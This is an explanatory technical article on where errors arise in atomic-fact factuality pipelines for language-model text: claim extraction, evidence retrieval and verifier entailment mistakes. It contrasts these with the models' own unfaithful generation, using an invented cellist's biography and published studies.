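# Error sources in atomic-fact factuality pipelines: retrieval failures, entailment mistakes and unfaithful generation, and how to measure each

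## How a text becomes a factuality score

Factuality evaluation measures how much of a language model's writing is correct. Evaluators can mark a short answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference, but a biography or a page of history makes dozens of statements and has no single reference answer. Since 2023, the usual method for such texts has been the atomic-fact pipeline, a program that splits the text into small statements, searches for evidence on each, labels each one supported or unsupported, and reports the supported share as a score. Researchers use these scores to compare and train models, and AI companies publish figures from similar checks when they release a model.

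A statement may be labeled unsupported because the model got something wrong, or because the pipeline garbled the statement, missed the evidence, or misread the evidence it found. The score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Why long answers need checking claim by claim

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) argues for scoring small statements separately, using biographies written by three commercial systems of the time. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, which makes them hard to label as a whole. If one unsupported statement makes the whole text wrong, a biography with a single wrong date scores zero, the same as one that is mostly fabricated. A "partly supported" label avoids this, but people disagree about when it applies. The share of small statements that were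 supported was 66.7% for one of the paper's two example biographies and 10% for the other, while the strict rule gives both zero.

Whether errors are counted per claim or per response still changes results for current models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response, so each response has more chances to contain an error.

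### One biography, nine claims

Suppose someone asks the *subject model*, the language model whose text is being tested, for a musician's biography, and it writes the passage below. The people, film and prize in this example are invented.

> Ines Halvorsen is a Norwegian cellist who was born in Bergen in 1971 and teaches at the academy there. She played on the soundtrack of *The Salt Road*, which Per Dahl directed. She won the Nordic Strings Prize in 2004 and keeps bees.

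The first step is *claim extraction*. The program splits the text into sentences and prompts a language model to break each sentence into *atomic claims*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Ideally, each claim also makes sense on its own, with pronouns such as "she" replaced by names.

The next step is retrieval. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes the original FActScore procedure, in which the program combines the topic with the claim, searches with the result and keeps the five most relevant passages. FActScore takes them only from the Wikipedia article about the person in question. These passages are the *evidence packet*.

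A second language model, the *verifier*, then receives the packet, the claim and the question "True or False?". The program looks for the first "True" or "False" in each reply and counts the results. Later pipelines keep the same structure. For example, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) formalises the task as a decomposer, a retriever and a verifier, followed by a step that aggregates the labels.

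Here is how Halvorsen's biography might fare.

| Atomic claim | The facts | What the packet holds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halvorsen is Norwegian | Correct | States it | Supported |
| Halvorsen is a cellist | Correct | States it | Supported |
| Halvorsen was born in Bergen | Correct | States it | Supported |
| Halvorsen was born in 1971 | Wrong: 1973 | Gives 1973 | Unsupported |
| Halvorsen teaches at the academy there | Correct, in Bergen | She teaches at the Bergen academy, but the verifier cannot tell where "there" is | Unsupported |
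| Halvorsen played on the soundtrack of *The Salt Road* | Correct | "The solo cello in *The Salt Road* is hers", which the verifier misreads | Unsupported |
| Per Dahl directed *The Salt Road* | Correct | Nothing; the film has its own article | Unsupported |
| Halvorsen won the Nordic Strings Prize in 2004 | Wrong: only shortlisted | Mentions the 2004 shortlist, which the verifier takes for a win | Supported |
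| Halvorsen keeps bees | Correct | Nothing; only a local newspaper reported it | Unsupported |

Four claims out of nine pass, so the biography scores 44%. In fact seven of the nine are correct, which is 78%.

### The FActScore formula

Min and colleagues define the score of one response $y$ as the supported fraction of its claims, and the score of a model as the average of those fractions:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

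$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\big[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,\big]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of atomic claims in $y$, $C$ is the knowledge source, $M$ is the subject model and $X$ is the set of prompts. The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. The score is averaged over responses, so a biography with three claims counts as much as one with sixty. Refusals don't lower the score because the average includes only prompts that the model answered.

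The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair comes close to meeting these conditions, though it does not fully meet them. Where two of their annotators disagreed about a claim, about 70% of the cases were open to real debate, such as whether Chadwick Boseman was "a producer" because he once produced a music video. Wikipedia's pages on the politician Tim Fischer gave two different starting years for the same ambassadorship. Claims are weighted equally for convenience, so a claim about Halvorsen's bees counts as much as one about her year of birth.

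Human annotators applying this definition gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Those scores are now out of date. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured about 94.5% for GPT-4o on 100-word biographies and 90.5% on 500-word ones, but it used an automatic checker that also searches the web, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Min and colleagues also built an automatic estimator, whose overall score can be close to the human score even when many individual labels are wrong.

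### VeriScore and web evidence

FActScore suits texts made almost entirely of checkable facts, but ordinary answers also contain advice, opinions and comparisons. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a response that likens the pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. A pipeline that extracts everything will look for evidence for this comparison, find none, and lower the model's score.

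VeriScore therefore extracts only *verifiable* claims, which describe a single event or state with the modifiers needed to specify it. The extracting model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "there" with "Bergen". VeriScore then submits each claim unchanged as a Google query and collects the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results as evidence. SAFE, another pipeline from 2024, also uses Google. According to Zhao and colleagues, it splits the response into facts, rewrites each to stand alone, discards irrelevant ones, and runs five rounds of query and search by default before judging each remaining fact.

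Keeping modifiers attached to a claim can change the score. Suppose a text says someone was "born in Bergen in 1971" and only the year is wrong. FActScore splits the phrase into two facts and gives credit for Bergen. Under VeriScore's rules the phrase can stay a single claim, which gets no credit because the year is wrong.

VeriScore also addresses a loophole in FActScore, which measures only precision and so favours a model that writes one safe sentence. Its final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and a kind of recall. This recall is the number of supported claims divided by $K$ and capped at 1, where $K$ is the median number of claims that the tested models produce in that domain. With $K = 8$, Halvorsen's biography has a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.47.

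A model can achieve high precision by making very few claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one small model with five published methods for improving factuality. On biographies, the FAITH method had the highest precision, but its answers had shrunk to an average of 0.6 claims each, and its F1@K was by far the lowest. However, $K$ depends on which models are in the comparison, and they found that changing that set of models could move the F1@K of identical responses by more than 0.1.

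### True, supported, retrieved

A single "unsupported" label merges three questions, and the biography has a different answer to each.

- Is the claim true? Seven of the nine are.
- Does the chosen source support it? Wikipedia as a whole supports six, since no article mentions the bees.
- Does the evidence packet support it? Five, if "there" means Bergen. The director's name is in the film's article, which a search confined to Halvorsen's own page never reaches.

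The pipeline passed four, and one of those was the prize she did not win.

Min and colleagues deliberately chose source support as the standard, arguing that sources conflict and that a claim should be judged against a source readers trust. By that standard, the label on the bee claim is right, because Wikipedia does not support the claim. Anyone who reads the score as a rate of false statements is instead using truth as the standard, which makes the same label a *false flag*, a true claim marked unsupported. Evaluators therefore need to choose a standard before they can count a pipeline's errors.

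How much the choice of knowledge source matters depends on the setting. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about little-known people and found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention. That share is modest, though the sample is small. Zhao and colleagues found a wider gap when three annotators with full internet access judged 786 biographical claims: FActScore's labels matched the majority verdict 70% of the time, and SAFE's 84%. One of their examples, from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, is the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page supports this claim, although Flaherty's does not. Zhao and colleagues classify this as limited coverage, but the problem was a search too narrow to find the film's page.

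Amatya and colleagues report the largest effect. They took biography claims already checked against the web and rechecked them against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty points for every method that wrote at length, and the article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Two training methods that had scored below the untrained model now scored above it. Some of the drop in precision probably came from the search missing information that was in the article, because the second check used a keyword search over 25-word windows, which can miss relevant text.

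### Two labels or three

FActScore labels a claim "not supported" both when Wikipedia contradicts it and when Wikipedia has nothing on it. A three-way scheme separates these cases by labelling each claim supported, contradicted or not found. Some datasets, such as AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, add another label for conflicting evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses AVeriTeC alongside FEVER, which has three labels.

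The separation matters because contradiction is rare. Song and colleagues had annotators label 320 claims against the search results for each claim. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted nine and were inconclusive for 135. Because there were so few contradictions, they merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into "unsupported" for all later experiments. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, found the same pattern with a newer model. They had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the claims against Wikipedia, which supported 68.4%, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled.

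The score depends heavily on whether unsettled claims count in the denominator. GPT-5-mini's articles are 68% factual if those claims are included and roughly 98% if they are dropped. For Halvorsen, where the evidence contradicts only the birth year, dropping them raises the score from four ninths to four fifths. Both conventions are in use. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) applies a two-way label when building training data and a three-way label when testing models, and leaves "Not known" claims out of the test score.

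A "not found" label also depends partly on how thorough the search was. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three people labelled each claim, and if one found decisive evidence and another found none, the final label followed the evidence. This is sensible, but it implies that the second person answered "not enough information" because they stopped searching early. Missing evidence can sometimes count against a claim. When Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of PerplexityAI's errors, they treated some facts as wrong because a full Wikipedia page would have mentioned them if they were true. That reasoning works for a starring role in a famous film, but it is weak for minor details that a full page could leave out.

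### False flags and false passes

Once the standard is fixed, every claim falls into one of four cells. With truth as the standard, Halvorsen's nine sort like this.

| | Passed (labelled supported) | Flagged (labelled unsupported) |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct claim** | Correct pass: nationality, profession, birthplace | False flag: the academy (extraction error), the film's director (retrieval failure), the soundtrack (entailment mistake), the bees (absent from the source) |
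| **Incorrect claim** | False pass: the prize (entailment mistake) | Correct flag: the birth year |

*Unfaithful generation*, where the subject model states something that the facts do not support, accounts for the whole bottom row. The prize and the birth year are both the model's errors, but only the birth year lowered the score. The pipeline's own errors are the false flags and the *false passes*, which are incorrect claims that it labels supported. A *retrieval failure* occurs when evidence that would settle the claim never reaches the verifier. If the verifier has that evidence but draws the wrong conclusion, the error is an *entailment mistake*. Entailment mistakes produced both false flags and false passes here, and the other faults can too. For example, a search that returns the page of another Ines Halvorsen might confirm a false claim about this one.

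If the standard is Wikipedia support instead, the flag on the claim about bees counts as correct. The *artefact share*, the fraction of flagged claims that the pipeline got wrong rather than the subject model, then falls from four in five to three in five, although no label has changed.

False passes need a separate measure because reviewing flagged claims won't reveal them. *EAVer* (2026) uses the False Support Rate, which is the number of unsupported claims that the system labels supported, divided by the total number of unsupported claims. If we count a claim as unsupported when it is false, the rate for the Halvorsen example is one in two, because the prize and the birth year are both wrong and the system labeled only the prize supported.

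Real pipelines can be wrong more often when they reject a claim than when they accept one. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two authors labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, counting a claim as unsupported when the evidence did not settle it. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. The sample is small and comes from variants of a single 8-billion-parameter model.

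## True model errors: unfaithful generation

An atomic-fact pipeline is meant to catch unfaithful generation, which means errors the subject model itself made, such as Halvorsen's birth year and prize. A model writing from memory is unfaithful when its claims don't match the facts. A model writing from supplied text, such as search results, can also be unfaithful to that text. Its claims can match the text but not the facts, or the reverse.

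### Writing from memory and writing from sources

When a model writes from memory, its errors can have three origins, according to HALOGEN, a 2025 benchmark that *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises. The model may misremember something that was correct in its training data, repeat an error from the data, or make something up where the data contained nothing relevant. Halvorsen's wrong birth year could have any of these origins, and an evaluator who sees only the biography can't tell which.

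Errors from memory are more common for obscure subjects. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the start. Min and colleagues suggest that basic facts such as nationality come early in a biography and appear often in training data, and that one mistake leads to others later in the text. These are 2023 figures, and newer models score much higher on biographies.

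Developers try to reduce such errors with *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The subject model may still alter a detail in these passages or add something from memory that they don't contain. The evidence packet, which the verifier reads later, is separate from these passages and usually comes from a different search.

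### True but unfaithful, faithful but false

*Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering systems for companies, measures correctness and faithfulness separately. A response is correct if it contains the expected answer, and faithful if the evidence available to the model supports its claims.

*Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a true claim that is unfaithful. A model was asked which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, went on to win the Heisman Trophy. It correctly named Billy Vessels, but an automatic check found nothing in the retrieved passages to support the claim that he played in that game.

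PerplexityAI, the search-based system that Min and colleagues tested, by contrast made a false claim that was faithful to Wikipedia. It wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala "various" awards for a debut director. Wikipedia contained the same statement, but its own awards table listed only one, and the news article it cited for the statement did not support it.

*DRNOISE* (2026) deliberately creates this situation by giving research agents (programs that search for information and write up the results) a single plausible document with a false conclusion. The agents often adopted the conclusion, even on tasks they had previously solved, and sometimes when they had already retrieved the evidence against it. True sources can also lead to errors. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), search agents found true information about a neighbouring question and gave that question's answer instead.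 For example, an agent asked who won a prize in 2004 might name the 2005 winner.

Two equally accurate models can also differ in faithfulness. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that academic groups can run themselves, compares two versions of the Qwen model. Both answered about 87% of questions correctly, but the share of claims that a judge could trace to a specific retrieved passage was about nine percentage points higher for Qwen3.6 than for Qwen3.8.

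### Thirty unsupported claims from PerplexityAI

PerplexityAI could have scored 100% on FActScore by copying from the right Wikipedia page, but it scored well below that. To find out why, Min and colleagues took 30 random claims that human annotators had labelled unsupported and sorted them by type.

| Type | Share | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Wikipedia sentence contradicts a word, date or number | 33.3% | 10 | Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023 (Wikipedia: November 2020) |
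| One sentence contradicts the claim in some other way | 10% | 3 | The film *Zero* was successful (Wikipedia: a commercial failure) |
| The error shows only from the whole page | 23.3% | 7 | Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (neither page mentions the other) |
| Subjective | 16.7% | 5 | Chadwick Boseman's achievements "will surely prove" heroic |
| Irrelevant | 3.3% | 1 | Little information is available about Zamfir Arbore |
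| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 3.3% | 1 | The awards for *Kick* |
| Annotation error | 10% | 3 | Arbore worked for *Românul* (the newspaper's page confirms it, his own doesn't) |

The largest group is small slips in otherwise accurate sentences. For example, PerplexityAI described the baseball player Eric Hacker as his league's pitcher of the year, when he had been pitcher of the week. A verifier should catch this easily if it has the right sentence. Errors in how people or events relate to each other are harder to catch, because all the names match the source. According to Wikipedia, the politician William Waldegrave's father held a title created for an earlier Waldegrave, whose grandfather was King James II. PerplexityAI identified James II as William's grandfather.

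The subjective claims are harder to classify. PerplexityAI often copied opinions from Wikipedia. For example, it repeated a journalist's tribute to Boseman but dropped the attribution, presenting the opinion as fact.

Of the 30 claims, 20 were factual errors by the model, if we count claims that either a sentence or a whole page contradicts. A specific sentence contradicted only 13 of them, and the other seven were counted as errors because Wikipedia didn't mention what they claimed. The three annotation errors were claims that people had wrongly flagged, typically because they hadn't found the information on the subject's own page. With only 30 claims, a measured share of one third is compatible with a true share from about a fifth to a half.

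### Connections that no source makes

Models that write longer texts from many sources make another kind of error. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces STORM, a system that researches a topic online, drafts an outline and writes an article with citations. An automatic judge rated about 85% of the sentences as supported by their citations. One of the researchers then read every sentence rated unsupported in ten articles, setting aside any that the software had split wrongly, that had no citations or that were in fact supported.

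The most common remaining error was improper inference, in which the model connected pieces of information that the sources did not connect. An article on the Hawaiian town of Lahaina stated that religion had always been the most important part of life there, but the cited source discussed religion in Hawaii and never mentioned Lahaina. The other errors were inaccurate paraphrases and irrelevant citations. STORM wrote that the Crimean Bridge was "completed in June 2020", when the source reported only that it opened to freight trains that month. Another article cited a guide to the video game *Battlefield 2042* for a statement about the material LK-99.

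Ten experienced Wikipedia editors reviewed STORM's articles, and their comments mentioned 11 times that unrelated facts or sources had been tied together. An atomic-fact pipeline can miss this error because each fact may be supported even if the connection between them is invented. Shao and colleagues likewise argue that the problem goes beyond basic fact-checking.

STORM used GPT-4, but newer systems also have trouble combining documents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several models search the web, summarise what they find and pass it to a model that assembles a cited report. A component of MS-Agent that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences, while a component of AI-Q that summarised all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62%. The components run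 different models and the figures include citation mistakes, so combining documents may explain only part of the gap.

Hirsch and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from citation mistakes. A sentence is a hallucination if the text the model received doesn't fully support it. It is a citation mistake if the text supports the sentence, but the citations are missing or incomplete, or the supporting text had no citation of its own. The proportions of the two differed widely between the systems' final reports.

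| System | Sentences that their citations support | Share of errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

MS-Agent may have been more faithful than AI-Q, although its citations make it look far less reliable. Multiplying each system's error rate by the share of its errors that were hallucinations gives an estimate of roughly 8% of sentences hallucinated for MS-Agent and 13% for AI-Q. This estimate is crude because one sentence can contain several errors. TrajectoryKit, which runs a much smaller model throughout, often invented statistics and attributed them to its sources. Hirsch and colleagues think model strength explains most of these differences, but they did not test this by swapping models within a system.

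### Answering from memory despite the passages

A model can also receive useful passages and answer from memory anyway. Elchafei and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They took 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 from HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions that require several facts, and split them into about 35,000 smaller questions. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B then answered each one in three ways:

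- from five retrieved passages only, declining to answer if these were not enough
- from the passages and memory together
- from memory alone

The study categorizes each small question by comparing its three answers. "Evidence failure" means the search found nothing relevant and the model declined to answer from the passages. "Evidence overridden" means the search found relevant passages, but the model succeeded only when it could use its memory. Overriding accounted for 28.4% of the medical questions and 42.3% of those from HotpotQA, while evidence failure accounted for 7.0% and 5.8%. The study concludes that hallucinations come mainly from how models use evidence, and much less from failed searches.

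The categories are too loose to support that conclusion, because a passage counts as relevant if it resembles the question, whether or not it contains the answer. In the study's own example of overriding, the Billy Vessels question, the best passage had a similarity score of 0.82, but no passage supported the claim that Vessels played in the game. The model declined to answer when it could use only the passages. If the support check was right, the model behaved properly and retrieval failed.

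The evidence failure category must partly reflect how each model responds to weak evidence, not just failed searches. All three models received the same passages, yet their evidence failure rates on the medical questions ranged from 0.1% for Llama to 20.6% for Gemini.

The study is more convincing on what happens when a model may use its memory. On complex medical questions, Gemini's answers scored 0.176 for word overlap with the reference answers when it used only the passages, 0.357 when it could also use its memory, and 0.340 from memory alone. Letting the model use its memory improved the answers, but it also lets in claims that the passages don't support, which a check against the passages would flag even when they are true. All three models are small or old by late 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

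### Error rates on easy and hard prompts

How often a model gets facts wrong depends heavily on what it is asked. In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a set of 10,156 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. Language models wrote candidate prompts on topics from Wikipedia, and an automatic check removed those that Llama models answered well. Human annotators then edited or rejected prompts that were ambiguous, unanswerable or likely to have answers that change over time. A "hard" subset contains the 421 prompts on which some Claude and GPT models got only about half their claims right.

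Six leading models of early 2025 answered the prompts using 20 retrieved passages. For each model and prompt set, annotators took 100 sentences, corrected the extracted claims where necessary and searched the web for evidence. Because people corrected and judged the claims, the results should contain fewer pipeline errors than an automatic score.

About 60% of claims were factual on the hard subset of FACTORY and 75% on FACTORY as a whole. On two older prompt sets, about 85% were factual for the hard part of FactBench and over 90% for LongFact.

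The 40% includes claims for which the annotators found no support online, so it is not a rate of false statements. It is also high by design, because the researchers chose prompts that similar models had already answered badly. The annotators checked claims against the web rather than the 20 passages given to the models, so the test measured whether claims were correct, not whether they were faithful to those passages.

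To find out why the hard prompts are hard, Chen and colleagues replaced 100 of them with simple questions about each name in the prompt and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer without retrieval. Precision rose but stayed lower than on the older sets. The models apparently lacked some of the basic facts and had trouble combining the ones they knew.

The figure for the older sets is out of date. *HalluHard* (2026) reports that models in the GPT-5 family can reach a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, even without web access. At that rate, a pipeline that wrongly flags 2% of correct claims produces about twice as many false flags as there are real errors.

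### Measuring unfaithful generation on its own

To separate the model's errors from the pipeline's, an evaluator needs the exact text that the subject model read. Hirsch and colleagues took it from each system's logs, because downloading the web pages again can run into paywalls or return different content. For each sentence in the report, a judge model copies out every passage in the logged text that might support it. If the judge decides that these passages together don't support the whole sentence, the sentence counts as a hallucination. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, the full method, including its citation checks, agreed with the human verdict 76% of the time, so its results also need human checking.

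The logs in *MuninAI* left out the passages retrieved in some stages, so the judge could not verify claims based on them, and a comparison of faithfulness found no difference between systems. The judge also gave no credit to correct claims that needed support from two passages, which penalises a model for combining sources properly.

Outside auditors usually can't see what a commercial model read, so they check its statements against the pages it cites. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) did this for medical topics in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. An automatic checker found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements with direct citations. The checker was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%. Some of the unsupported statements may still be true, or may come from another page that the model read.

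When a model writes purely from memory, there is no source text to compare its output with, so an evaluator can only check whether the claims are true. *HalluHard* addresses this by requiring models to quote their sources word for word, which gives the evaluator quotes to look up.

The evaluator also needs separate labels for contradicted claims and claims not found in the evidence. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a study of systems that store and retrieve past conversations, the judge that assigns such labels isn't given the reference answer, so that answer can't influence its decision on whether the evidence supports a claim.

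Finally, calling a claim false requires positive evidence against it. This is easy when only one answer can be right. For example, a reliable record that Halvorsen was born in 1973 rules out 1971. When a source just does not mention what is claimed, the evaluator needs further evidence, such as a film's full cast list or the name of the person who won the prize.

Once the evaluator has confirmed that the atomic claim matches what the subject model wrote, the two checks combine as follows.

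| Text the model read | Independent evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | Confirms it | Correct and faithful; any flag is the pipeline's error |
| Supports the claim | Contradicts it | Faithful to a source that is wrong |
| Doesn't support the claim | Confirms it | True but unfaithful |
| Doesn't support the claim | Contradicts it | Confirmed model error |
| Either | Settles nothing | Truth unknown |

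Claims in the last row belong in a separate count. Under this stricter standard, PerplexityAI's seven whole-page errors would stay in that count until someone found evidence against them.

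## Errors in extracting claims

The checks described so far depend on each atomic claim matching what the subject model wrote. Before any search begins, the extracting model may omit something, add something or change the meaning when it rewrites a sentence as claims.

### Seven errors from one sentence

Suppose the biography of Ines Halvorsen, the invented cellist, continues with a sentence about *The Salt Road*:

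> The film's haunting score, which she helped to record in Bergen, won two national prizes in 2009.

The musical score actually won its prizes in 2010, and the rest of the sentence is correct. A good extractor would produce one claim about the recording, which is correct, and one about the prizes, which has the wrong year, so the sentence should score one out of two. The table shows how a single extraction error changes that result, even if the search and the verifier work perfectly.

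| Error | What the extractor produces | Effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost context | "The cellist helped to record the film's score in Bergen" | The verifier can't tell which cellist or film: false flag | 0 of 2 |
| Dropped qualifier | "The score of *The Salt Road* won two national prizes" | Without the year the claim is true, so the model's error passes | 2 of 2 |
| Changed scope | "Halvorsen recorded the whole score of *The Salt Road* in Bergen" | She recorded only part of it: false flag | 0 of 2 |
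| Invented content | "Halvorsen helped to record the score of *The Salt Road* in Bergen Cathedral" | The model never mentioned a cathedral: false flag | 0 of 2 |
| Opinion treated as fact | An extra claim, "The score of *The Salt Road* is haunting" | No evidence can settle it, and the denominator grows | 1 of 3 |
| Omitted claim | Nothing about the prizes | The wrong year goes unchecked, and the denominator shrinks | 1 of 1 |
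| Duplicated claim | The recording claim twice, in different words | One correct statement counts twice | 2 of 3 |

Most of these errors can raise or lower the score. Duplicating the prize claim, for example, would lower it, and dropping a condition can turn a correct statement into a false one. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case from SAFE. A model had written that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the fall in price without the condition.

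*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes similar faults in VeriScore. One response said that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that *navigating* a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, then labelled it unsupported. It also extracted a claim about what "the riverbank" symbolises from an essay on the short story "Araby", without naming the story. It extracted no claims from a letter written in a computer data format, although the letter attributed a quotation to Admiral Chester Nimitz.

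VeriScore instructs its extractor to write claims that make sense alone. This helps prevent unclear claims but can cause another error, because it encourages the extractor to fill in details. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) compared three extractors and found that VeriScore's claims were the most self-contained. But when they read some of the claims, they saw that VeriScore sometimes added information that the source text didn't contain.

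### How large a claim should be

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims shows exactly where an error is, instead of mixing true and false parts in one claim, but it loses context. The TriQua paper illustrates this with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." VeriScore keeps it as one claim, which gets no credit if the year is wrong. RefChecker, which writes claims as triples of subject, relation and object, puts the population figure in one claim and the year and the exclusion in two others. A source that counts the overseas departments would then seem to contradict the population claim, although the original sentence was right.

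The size of the unit being graded has a large effect on the score. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) graded the same biographies by claim and by sentence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences, which contained about five claims each. Part of the gap arose because subjective claims were removed but every sentence was kept. Two grading models also agreed more on claims than on sentences, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.78 to 0.84 on claims and 0.63 to 0.70 on sentences, where 1 is perfect.

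Splitting a sentence into too many claims can make the verdict on the whole sentence less accurate. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* counts a sentence as supported only if all its claims pass. With the same Llama model and sentences from PerplexityAI, FActScore's instructions produced 10.8 claims per sentence and VeriScore's produced 2.5. The accuracy of the sentence verdicts was 65.7 with FActScore's claims and 71.6 with VeriScore's, on a 100-point scale that gives both labels equal weight.

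Splitting a sentence into more claims can reduce accuracy because each claim is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake. If the verifier wrongly flagged 5% of correct claims, and a sentence passed only when all its claims did, a fully correct sentence would pass about 57% of the time if split into 10.8 claims and about 88% of the time if split into 2.5. A score that reports the share of claims supported doesn't compound errors this way, but it is still less accurate if small claims lose the context the verifier needs.

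Splitting texts into too few claims did no better. Across all the study's tests, DyDecomp averaged 1.7 claims per text and scored about 66, while the study's own trained extractor averaged 8.1 and scored 71.8. The two use different models, so how finely they split the text may not explain the whole difference.

To keep both precision and context, TriQua stores a core statement with its qualifiers attached. The verifier sees them all together and identifies which part is wrong. Each part counts separately in the score, so a wrong year in the French example would make one unit out of three incorrect. On 157 human-labelled ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average. Counting each claim with its qualifiers as a single unit raised the difference to 9.2 points. The gain is modest, and the test favours fine counting because the human scores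 also count small facts.

However, attaching qualifiers creates duplicates. From a sentence about the titles Ronaldo won while playing for Corinthians, TriQua produces two facts, one for each title, and attaches the club to both. Counting the club twice would make the denominator four, although the sentence contains three pieces of information, so TriQua removes such repeats before scoring. Without that step, its scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.5 points.

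Another option is to split sentences only when necessary. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) represents each sentence as a graph of its entities, such as people, places and dates, with a line between any two that the sentence connects. If the graph is in one piece and no two entities are more than three lines apart, the verifier judges the whole sentence. Otherwise it judges each connection separately, with the full sentence as context, and the system rewrites only the unresolved parts as new claims.

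Results from TriQua support leaving short texts whole. With the evidence supplied, so that no search was needed, a verifier scored 86.2 when it read each short claim unsplit, 85.9 with TriQua's facts, 83.6 with VeriScore's claims and 81.1 with RefChecker's. A long response may still need splitting so that each part gets its own search.

### What people found when they checked the claims

Three studies had people compare extracted claims with the original responses.

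| Study | Texts | Checked by | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and colleagues | 15 responses about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains | Two authors | 410 claims: 1 unfaithful to the response, 13 not self-contained, 3 missing |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | 21 responses to varied instructions | One author | 401 claims: none invented, about 10% unverifiable for lack of detail, about 1% with a changed meaning; omissions in 29% of responses |
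| Liu and colleagues (VeriFact) | Responses to 14 prompts from real users | Four annotators | 451 claims: 12.7% incomplete; 1.24 missing relations per response |

Bouchard et al. and Rajendhran et al. found almost no invented content, while the VeriFact annotators looked only for incomplete and missing claims. The three studies reported rates of missing context from 3% to 13%, but each counted something different.

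Bouchard and colleagues asked whether a reader could interpret each claim without its surrounding text. Claims typically failed because they used pronouns instead of names. The VeriFact annotators also marked claims as incomplete if they made sense alone but had lost part of their meaning. Half of their incomplete claims lacked a condition, as in the gold example. Another 38% were ambiguous, and 6% made a comparison without naming the other side, such as "the newer model is faster".

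The 10% in the VeriFastScore study isn't strictly an extraction error rate. Rajendhran and colleagues write that names, dates and other details were missing "in the original model response", so no extractor could have restored them. If a subject model writes that "a major study" confirmed something without naming the study, a faithful extractor will pass on an uncheckable claim. An evaluator may want to report such vague writing separately from false statements and pipeline errors.

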